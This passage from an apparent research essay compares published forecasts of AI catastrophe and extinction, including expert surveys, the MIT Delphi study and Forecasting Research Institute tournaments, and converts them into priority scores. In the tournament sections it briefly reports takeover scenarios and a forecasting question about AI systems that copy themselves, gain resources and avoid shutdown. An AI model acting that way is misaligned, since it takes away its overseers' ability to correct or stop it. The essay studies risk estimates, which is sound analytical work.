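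The neglectedness estimate has to match the baseline as well. 80,000 Hours usually counts only "direct effort", from groups that set out to work on the problem, and leaves out "indirect effort" by companies and others whose work happens to help. It corrects for this in the solvability score, because it expects doubling direct effort to achieve less when others do most of the useful work. This approach fits reasonably well with Shah's version of no intervention, which also assumes that other people's work continues.

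Growth in the field is harder to handle. Suppose 10,000 people work on AI risk today, and a forecaster who gives a 10% probability of catastrophe assumes that number will reach 100,000. Doubling today's workforce would add 10,000 people, which is only 10% of the forecast workforce. If returns are logarithmic, adding them achieves log₂(1.1), or about a seventh, of what doubling the forecast workforce would. An analyst who uses today's headcount for neglectedness, but scores solvability as if the extra 10,000 people would double the future workforce, makes the total about 1.7 points too high.

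### When an estimate changes the risk

Unlike most forecasts of asteroid impacts, an unconditional estimate of AI catastrophe can change the risk it estimates. If enough people believe a high estimate, they may put more effort into prevention, which lowers the risk. Belief in a low estimate may reduce that effort and raise the risk.

As an illustration, suppose p₀ is 20% and the fraction of the risk that people remove is five times whatever probability they believe. If everyone believes 5%, they remove a quarter of the risk and leave 15%. If everyone believes 15%, they remove three quarters and leave 5%. Only one forecast comes true, which is 10%: people remove half of the risk, and 10% is what remains. Writing q for the published estimate and f(q) for the response to it, the forecaster has to solve:

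q = p₀(1 − f(q))

The rule is invented, and a single analyst's estimate rarely has much influence. But the rule shows why a warning can be reasonable when issued and look alarmist afterwards, and why an accurate forecaster has to predict the public's reaction as well as the technology's behaviour.

Something like this may have happened in 2023. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord describes how Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, expressed deep concern about AI in May and later that month joined many others in signing a statement on the risk of extinction. In October and November, President Biden signed an executive order on the safety of frontier AI, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, and the US and UK each launched an AI safety institute. The release of ChatGPT, which had already raised public concern, also contributed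 to this response. But Ord also describes a race that had spread from AI labs to the largest companies on Earth, and worries that it will lead to riskier deployments. A response that increased the risk would make f negative and the unconditional risk higher than p₀.

Ord's overall verdict on AI was "mixed", and he saw no clear rise or fall in the total risk. He gave no new probabilities, saying his old ones were rounded and none had moved very far. His 10% estimate already assumed a substantial response, so even a lot of government activity is a reason to change it only if the response is stronger or weaker than he predicted.

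In the same talk, Ord uses climate change to distinguish two ways a risk estimate can fall. People have cut emissions below the level expected under business as usual, which made the risk smaller. Scientists have also narrowed the range for how much warming a given amount of carbon causes, which showed that the risk had always been smaller than estimated. In the algebra above, the emissions cuts raise f and the narrower range lowers p₀. Both changes reduce the unconditional estimate through the same formula, but people working on the problem can take credit only for the increase in f.

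### Two scenarios in the MIT Delphi study

Most estimates come with only one baseline. Saeri and colleagues asked the same experts about two, so their study gives some idea of how much prevention the experts think is achievable. The study used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers and reasons between rounds.

The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The researchers recruited panelists through direct invitations, nominations by other participants, professional networks and a public form. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to misaligned systems. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had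 between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

They did this once for business as usual and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. Under business as usual, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, it was still above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

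Applying the baseline formula to some of the risks gives the following:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fraction removed | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% | 0.5 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% | 0.5 |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 39% | 0.4 |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% | 47% | 0.6 |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 58% | 0.8 |

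These fractions are close to the halving that Ord and Shah had in mind. I wouldn't read much into the agreement, because the outcomes are so different. The description of pragmatic mitigations was also deliberately brief, and the researchers acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. They also can't tell whether the larger reductions reflect risks that are easier to address or risks that started higher.

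Each estimate assumes a particular scenario, so an unconditional forecast would also require the probability of each scenario, which the experts weren't estimating. If the two scenarios were equally likely and were the only possibilities, the unconditional figure for dangerous capabilities would be the average of 21.5% and 12%, or about 17%. But governments could do much more than the pragmatic scenario assumes, or companies could abandon precautions they take now.

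In the study's business-as-usual scenario, the experts assumed that existing practices would continue. Public accounts describe this baseline unclearly, much as they did with Shah's interview. The study's official page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describes the business-as-usual results as holding "under current trajectories", which a reader could take to include safety measures already on the way. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), one of the researchers describes the same scenario as what happens "if no action is taken".

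The more serious obstacle to using these percentages in a scale score is the low bar for "catastrophic", which starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In MIT FutureTech's published severity table, the same level also includes an existential threat to humanity and a global loss of privacy. The experts were to judge a risk that could cause several types of harm by the most severe one, so an event could qualify without killing anybody. A million deaths would be an appalling disaster, but that is about one person in 8,000, and population growth would normally make up the number within days.

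Entering the results in the extinction column anyway produces absurdly high scores. In this study, environmental harm, which covers problems such as the energy use and carbon footprint of data centres, has a 12% chance of a catastrophic outcome even with pragmatic mitigations. The formula converts that to a score of 16.2, slightly above the 16 in the rubric's example of eliminating the risks of both nuclear war and pandemics.

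Adding up the risks would make the baseline worse. Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't assess the chance of at least one catastrophe and that the outcomes are probably correlated. Some categories also overlap. For example, a bioweapon made with the help of AI could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

To convert any of these figures, an analyst would need to know what share of the future's value an average "catastrophic" outcome would destroy, and the study has no data on that. The ratio between the two scenarios may be more useful than either percentage, but only if mitigations reduce the chance of extinction by the same proportion as the chance of a $100 billion loss. They might not, since better security could prevent many expensive cyberattacks but do very little to stop a misaligned system from taking over.

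## What surveys of AI researchers report

The 5% that headlines have presented as AI researchers' estimate of extinction risk comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its questions about catastrophe include no instruction to leave out future prevention, so the answers are best read as unconditional in that respect. An analyst can put them into the score formula without changing the baseline.

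### How the 2023 round worked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey by Grace's team. In October 2023 the team tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR). They found email addresses for 20,066 people, but about 1,600 of the addresses didn't work. Of the people they could reach, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

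The team first ran a pilot in which they offered $50 to one random group and nothing to another. The group offered money responded at a much higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. In the invitation, they described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. People who answered may still differ from those who didn't, though the team checked for such bias and found none large enough to change the results much.

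To keep the survey short, the software gave each person a random selection of the questions. It also randomly assigned each person one of three versions of the extinction question. About half got the first version and a quarter got each of the others. The three versions together received 2,637 answers, from 95% of participants, but some readers have seen the 655 answers to one version and wrongly concluded that most people skipped the subject. Because the versions were assigned randomly, any difference between them too big to be chance must come from the wording.

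### The questions and the answers

In the first and third versions, the cause of extinction or disempowerment is "future AI advances". The second version has a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Only the third version includes the 100-year time limit.

Almost everyone also answered the broader question, which assumes that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point. The survey defines this as machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question listed five possible effects on humanity: "extremely good", "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad".

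The results below combine figures from the paper with scores from the formula, which treats each outcome as a total loss of the future's value:

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more | Score from median | Score from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% | 15.4 | 16.4 |
| The same, because people can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% | 16.0 | 16.6 |
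| Extinction or disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% | 15.4 | 16.3 |
| "Extremely bad" effect, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% | 15.4 | 15.9 |

All eight scores fall within 1.2 points of each other. For someone relying on this survey, the choice of row is therefore unlikely to reorder a ranking in which gaps of three points count as close.

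However, the median in the second row, for extinction or disempowerment through losing control of AI, is twice the median for those outcomes from AI by any route. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the routes and can't be more likely than all of them together. The gap between the two means is also too large to put down to chance. Each person saw only one version of the question, so the inconsistency is between groups of respondents, not within any one person's answers.

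The 5% in the last row is conditional on high-level machine intelligence existing, so it needs a small conversion. If there is a 90% chance that people ever build it, and no such risk otherwise, the 5% becomes 4.5% and the score drops by 0.1.

The 5% comes from researchers who were optimistic on balance. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the average respondent put 52% on the two good outcomes and 27% on the two bad ones. About two thirds of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

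### How widely the answers differ

A median of 5% doesn't mean that 5% of researchers expect a disaster, a misreading that Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, warns against. The published percentages for the "extremely bad" outcome in 2023 can be turned into rough bands:

| Probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | 42% |
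| 5% to under 10% | 20% |
| 10% to under 25% | 28% |
| 25% or more | 10% |

The answers to the first extinction question are more spread out. Their interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, is 19 percentage points. The 25th percentile must be between 0% and the median of 5%, so the 75th must be between 19% and 24%. A quarter of these researchers therefore gave roughly 20% or more, and these high answers raise the mean to more than three times the median.

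The low answers matter too, because the score is logarithmic. Grace suspects that many people who entered 0% or 1% would have done better to enter a tiny fraction of a percent. This would hardly affect the group's median or mean, but for any one of them it could be the difference between a score of 14 and 8.

The median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the two later rounds, the medians for the first two extinction questions also stayed the same, at 5% and 10%. Medians can hide large changes in opinion when people favour round numbers. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The median didn't move because the middle respondent was still among those who answered 5%. It had also stayed at 5% between 2016 and 2022, although Grace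 found that the share who thought an extremely bad outcome at least as likely as not had tripled, from 3% to 9%.

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked a similar group, 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, about the same five outcomes. The median probability for "extremely bad" was 2%, according to the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Using 2% instead of 5% lowers the scale score by only 0.8 points, but the median varies more between surveys than Grace's three rounds alone suggest.

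### What has happened since

The 2023 answers are three years old, and AI has advanced a long way since. The respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that by 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in 2031, eight years earlier than they had predicted in 2023.

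It isn't clear how much this should change their estimates of catastrophe. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the even-odds date moved up from 2060 to 2047, but the median estimates for extinction did not change and the mean for an extremely bad outcome fell. An even earlier date would do little by itself to change the 100-year estimate, since 2047 is already well inside the century. Faster progress would have to raise the risk in some other way, for example by leaving less time to learn how to control the systems.

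The 2023 round is the latest in the series with published results. Grace ran another round in 2024, and in October 2025 the AI Impacts FAQ described the results as "coming soon", but they were still unpublished in mid-2026.

None of the newer surveys is a straightforward replacement. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, when Grace's team asked what pace of progress would make researchers most optimistic, 35% chose slower and 38% chose faster. The two questions are too different to measure a change, though the answers hint at growing worry. A preference for slowing down also can't go into the formula as a probability, since someone might want a slower pace because of unemployment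 or cyberattacks and still think extinction very unlikely.

In 2025 and 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the MIT Delphi study asked experts for probabilities, but they recruited their experts differently and defined most of their outcomes by deaths or financial losses.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the most recent use of Grace's first extinction question, in an adapted form, but it surveyed the audience at a Harvard event, so it does not update the results for AI researchers. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5% and the median was in the 40–60% band. Compared with the 2023 researchers' answers, these add about one point to a score based on the mean and two points to one based on the median. However, the respondents had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, and they picked from bands instead of typing a number. The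 question also included the word "unimpeded", which may have led some of them to leave out future prevention and give something closer to a no-intervention estimate.

### Whether machine-learning researchers are the right people to ask

Several researchers whom Grace's team invited to take part have criticised the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading it. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions take the perspective of people already worried about extinction, and that some require respondents to assume machines will one day outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He objects that the survey encourages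 speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and so draws attention away from harms AI is already causing.

This criticism only partly fits the survey. The assumption Dietterich objects to appears in the five-outcome question but not in the three extinction questions, whose medians are just as high or higher. One of the three names loss of control as the cause, and it got the highest answers of all. The survey also asked about more ordinary harms. Of eleven possible problems over the next thirty years, respondents were most concerned about the spread of false information, which 86% said deserved substantial or extreme concern.

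Critics also object that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, the movement from which much of the concern about AI extinction comes. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team had little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went on paying respondents in order to reduce bias. That is a reasonable defence of the team's motives, but its interests may still have influenced which questions it thought worth asking.

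The more basic problem is that publishing papers on machine learning doesn't train anyone to forecast what society will do with the technology. In Carlsmith's argument, the final probability depends on six premises. Machine-learning researchers have relevant knowledge about whether powerful AI agents are feasible and whether they are hard to align. They may know no more than other educated people about what companies will deploy under competitive pressure, how governments will respond to early accidents, or whether an AI system could defeat an army. Grace and her colleagues acknowledge in the paper that their respondents may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors.

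Few of the respondents had specialised in the subject, and only about 10% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a separate survey in which many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. "P(doom)" is the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. A respondent with that background may have answered the extinction question without having come across the main arguments on either side.

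Researchers who had thought more about the issue gave somewhat higher estimates. On the extinction questions, the median was 9% among those who had thought about it a lot and 5% among those who had thought about it little, a difference of half a point on the scale score. People who study the arguments for concern may find them persuasive, but people who are already worried also have more reason to think about the subject. The survey can't separate these two explanations.

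Other answers suggest that many respondents hadn't connected their probability to the rest of their views. More than half said that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Although 54% considered aligning advanced AI very important or among the most important problems in the field, they were evenly split on whether working on it today was more or less valuable than working on other problems in AI. Yet a 5% chance of extinction is close to the top of the 80,000 Hours rubric. Some researchers may have thought the problem too hard or too early to work on, which would lower solvability without changing scale. Others, as Dietterich suspects, probably didn't do a careful risk analysis before answering.

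Surveying more researchers like those who responded wouldn't help much, because their average opinion is already known quite precisely. The answers to the first extinction question have a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so the standard error of the mean is 23 ÷ √1,321, or about 0.6 points. The best argument for taking a crowd of non-forecasters seriously is that averaging many guesses can cancel out errors that differ from person to person, but it can't remove an error that most of the crowd shares.

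Surveying a different group of researchers might help more. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, points out that the survey left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. Grace's team expanded from two venues to six in 2023 and found that researchers from the added venues held very similar opinions, but those venues were also technical, so the result is weak evidence on Mitchell's point. Mitchell also suspects that busy senior people ignore such invitations. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee. Their views were about the same as everyone else's, though, with 59% giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% overall.

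Grace says in the AI Impacts FAQ that there is little reason to think the forecasts are very reliable, but she defends the survey on two grounds. First, it shows that the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction is false. If that claim were true, it would be a strong reason for the public to relax. Second, she argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because any decision to regulate a technology or to rush it already depends on somebody's guess about its benefits and harms. The guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

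The first argument is strongest against very low estimates. Suppose an analyst's own probability is 0.01%, which gives a score of 10, and the analyst thinks there is a one in ten chance that the survey's 5% is the better number. The weighted average is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.01%, or about 0.5%, which raises the score to 13.4. An analyst who starts at 20% and gives the survey the same weight ends up at 18.5%, which lowers the score by less than 0.1. A sceptic who wants to keep a score near 10 therefore needs to be almost certain that the researchers are wrong, and their lack of training in forecasting isn't enough to justify that certainty.

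Dietterich would prefer to fund research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit. Grace largely agrees. She thinks rough estimates like these are often a better reason to do urgent, more dedicated analysis of the issues than to act on the exact numbers.

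## What superforecasters and standing expert panels report

Dietterich suspected that many respondents to Grace's survey hadn't analysed the risk carefully first. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, has asked smaller groups to analyse it more carefully. Its participants write out their reasons and, in some projects, argue with people who disagree and earn money for accurate forecasts.

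### The persuasion tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chance of disaster from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes. About half were superforecasters, who had been among the most accurate forecasters in earlier tournaments on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. The rest were experts on the risks.

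The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute swaps these numbers, but its own results show that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80. More important for the AI estimates, only 30 AI experts answered the question about catastrophe, and 29 answered the one about extinction.

Participants worked through four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasoning as they discussed them in teams. The institute offered prizes for good reasoning and rewards for accuracy. Because outcomes in 2100 would be known too late to reward participants, it used "reciprocal scoring" for dates after 2030. Each person predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best.

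The median forecasts for AI were:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

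These are unconditional estimates, so the extinction figures can go straight into the score formula. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 gives a score of 13.2, and the experts' 3% gives 15.0. Grace's survey gives 15.4, which is close to the experts' score and about two points above the superforecasters', although its 5% also covers disempowerment.

The tournament's medians for extinction from any cause, 6% and 1%, are also quoted as its results for AI. The institute's research director presented them that way at one point in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Using them for AI would add 0.6 points to the experts' score and 0.8 to the superforecasters'.

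In the team discussions, people with low estimates stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to make the large effort needed to reach them. People with high estimates replied that there are many possible methods, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and that an AI system might need to succeed only once. The first argument is much stronger against extinction than against a takeover that leaves survivors, an outcome the tournament's questions didn't cover.

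The superforecasters gave AI high priority even though they thought an AI catastrophe was unlikely. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share, though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI one. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin, which would be a judgement about neglectedness in the 80,000 Hours framework.

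### Four months of argument, and little movement

The organisers had hoped that the two groups would persuade each other, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk fit the second description in one respect, because their long-range forecasts were extreme but their short-range forecasts were not. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

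Some participants gave more ordinary explanations in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One doubted that comment threads with long gaps between replies were suited to such complex topics. Another remembered a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week. A third commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

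In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people and much more support, in the adversarial collaboration whose definition of catastrophe Greenblatt criticised. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put AI extinction below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group had 11 experts whom the organisers expected to give more than 10% for an existential catastrophe. Because the organisers recruited the two groups to disagree, the medians of 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptical group don't measure how common either view is, and they shouldn't be averaged as if they came from a survey.

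Over eight weeks, participants read, debated online and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. In score terms, the two sides moved less than 0.4 points closer together.

Part of that movement had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to pay attention. In the baseline formula, these three raised f, the fraction of the risk that people will remove, and may not have changed their minds about the technology.

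Rosenberg and colleagues also checked whether the two sides had simply misunderstood each other. They asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and each group's summary of the other's case mostly matched what the other group had written. The sceptics' summaries did leave out one concerned participant's argument that survival, too, requires many things to go right. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris there was no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement.

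### What each side said would change its mind

The participants suggested about 250 possible "cruxes", events that would shift their estimates if they happened. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a 2030 deadline. For each event, participants gave the chance that it would happen and their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if it did. Some of the median answers were:

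| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
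| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are in a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |

The most informative question for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the five alignment researchers, who included Shah and Christiano, changed theirs, the concerned group's estimate could fall to 6%, but the sceptics' estimate wouldn't move. Demonstrations mattered more to the sceptics than theory. A theoretical solution to alignment would make no difference to them, but if evaluators found that AI systems could copy themselves and resist shutdown, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, which adds two points to the score.

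The sceptics could hardly have expected to change their minds, because a consistent forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone now at 0.1% can have at most a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher, since a larger chance would push that average above 0.1%. This also limits how much of the disagreement any one question can be expected to settle. The project's best question, about evaluators, would on average narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

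The conditional answers are rough. Conditional on AI killing large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events, the concerned group's median risk was 37% in a ten-minute forecast and 17% in one that took about an hour. With only 11 people in a group, a few changed answers can move the median a long way.

Differing expectations about technology explain little of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group, but they disagreed about what would follow. Many sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They also disagreed about how far to trust an argument with many steps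 and no direct evidence. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project suggested that this last difference might come from the positions themselves, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record.

### The newest panel

The tournament's forecasts are now four years old. In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, as well as members of the public. Most of its superforecasters earned the title in government-funded tournaments in the early 2010s, and the rest earned it on a public forecasting site. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. That is probably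 more thought than most surveys get, but far less than the 80 hours the sceptics spent in 2023.

The ninth survey, from May and June 2026, used the tournament's definition of a global catastrophe. The median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing one by 2100 if progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

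An analyst who wants one number has to weight the scenarios. If w is the probability of rapid progress and slow progress is the only alternative, the law of total probability gives:

P(catastrophe) = w × 10% + (1 − w) × 2%

A weight w of 80% on rapid progress gives 8% + 0.4%, or 8.4%. A weight of 50% gives 6%, and 20% gives 3.6%. The choice of w can change the score by at most 1.4 points, because 10% is five times 2%.

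The panel's own views imply a low w. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in the eighth survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about 20% by 2039, for a definition that leaves out physical work. These experts can't have thought the rapid scenario was likely by 2030, and an estimate based on their timelines would be closer to 2% than to 8.4%. A reader who thinks the panel underestimates the speed of progress can keep its conditional forecasts and use a higher w. There was already a hint of this in May, when the evaluation group METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take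 a person about three hours, with 80% reliability. The median expert had expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

One weakness of the calculation is that it has no term for progress that falls between a capable assistant and a system that beats the best humans at everything, which could easily happen. Suppose the analyst assigns a 30% probability to slow progress, 40% to something in between with an assumed 5% risk, and 30% to rapid progress. The total risk is then 0.6% + 2% + 3%, or 5.6%.

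The other weakness comes from using medians. The law of total probability holds for each person's beliefs, but it needn't hold for a group's medians. For example, three experts might give 1%, 2% and 10% for the slow scenario, and 30%, 5% and 10% for the rapid one. The medians are 2% and 10%, as in the real survey, and mixing them equally gives 6%. But mixing each expert's own answers equally gives 15.5%, 3.5% and 10%, and the median of those is 10%. Real experts would also disagree about the weights, and those who expect rapid progress might be the ones who find it most dangerous. The institute could avoid the problem by combining each expert's answers before taking the median.

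The 8.4% chance of catastrophe then has to be converted into a loss of future value. The tournament's AI experts gave a median probability of extinction that was a quarter of their median for catastrophe. Applying that ratio to 8.4% gives a 2.1% chance of extinction and a score of 14.6. The superforecasters' ratio was about 18%, which gives a 1.5% chance and a score of 14.4. Treating every global catastrophe as a total loss would give a score of 15.8. The ratios come from different people in 2022, and neither covers a takeover that most people survive, so 14.6 is a rough figure for extinction alone.

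In 2022 the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, while the new panel gives 10% even with rapid progress. The difference may only reflect who was asked, rather than experts becoming less worried. The 2022 figure came from 30 people whom the institute had recruited for a tournament on existential risk, and the new panel is a broader group.

The panel also estimated the risk of a global catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow scenario. Some experts argued that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. If so, comparisons between AI and pandemics need care, because a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help could be counted under both.

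The 2% and the 10% are the median expert's forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute's written highlights don't give superforecasters' figures for the same questions. On several related questions, though, superforecasters are no longer more cautious than the experts. They put a 70% chance on AI causing an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%. Their median date for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, is 2047, three years before the experts', but someone can expect powerful AI sooner than before and still think it very unlikely to kill everyone. Superforecasters are also more optimistic, with 70% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts.

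### Whether track record should decide

The best reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% is their measured record of accuracy. A commenter on the institute's summary of the 2023 project wrote that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if one fails to persuade a group of smart people chosen for their good predictions, that is a strong sign that it is wrong too.

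The superforecasters earned that record on very different questions. Most of the evidence on this kind of forecasting comes from geopolitical events within two years. In one comparison that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, questions were open for an average of 214 days. In 2022, the superforecasters were forecasting 78 years ahead, to 2100, about a technology that didn't exist yet.

The tournament now has a short record of its own. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, four of them about how well AI would do on particular tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability that each group had given to the results that actually occurred:

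| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. These results are good evidence that the superforecasters of 2022 had a poor model of how fast AI would improve, but not that the experts are better forecasters in general. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and on climate technology the experts did worse. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected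 $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The experts also expected about twice as much direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air as the superforecasters did, and both forecasts were far too high. Perhaps experts tend to expect their own field to change quickly, which would have helped them on the AI questions because AI did change quickly.

Suppose a reader begins by trusting superforecasters and experts equally, so that the extinction estimate is the average of 0.38% and 3%, or 1.7%. On average, the experts gave 2.5 times as much probability as the superforecasters to the four AI results that occurred. These results all reflect the same fast progress, so it's safer to count them as one piece of evidence than as four. Bayes' rule then raises the reader's trust in the experts from 50% to about 71%, which raises the estimate to 2.2% and the score from 14.5 to 14.7. Complete trust in the experts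 would raise the score only to 15.0. This calculation favors the experts, because it assumes that being right about test scores is evidence of being right about extinction.

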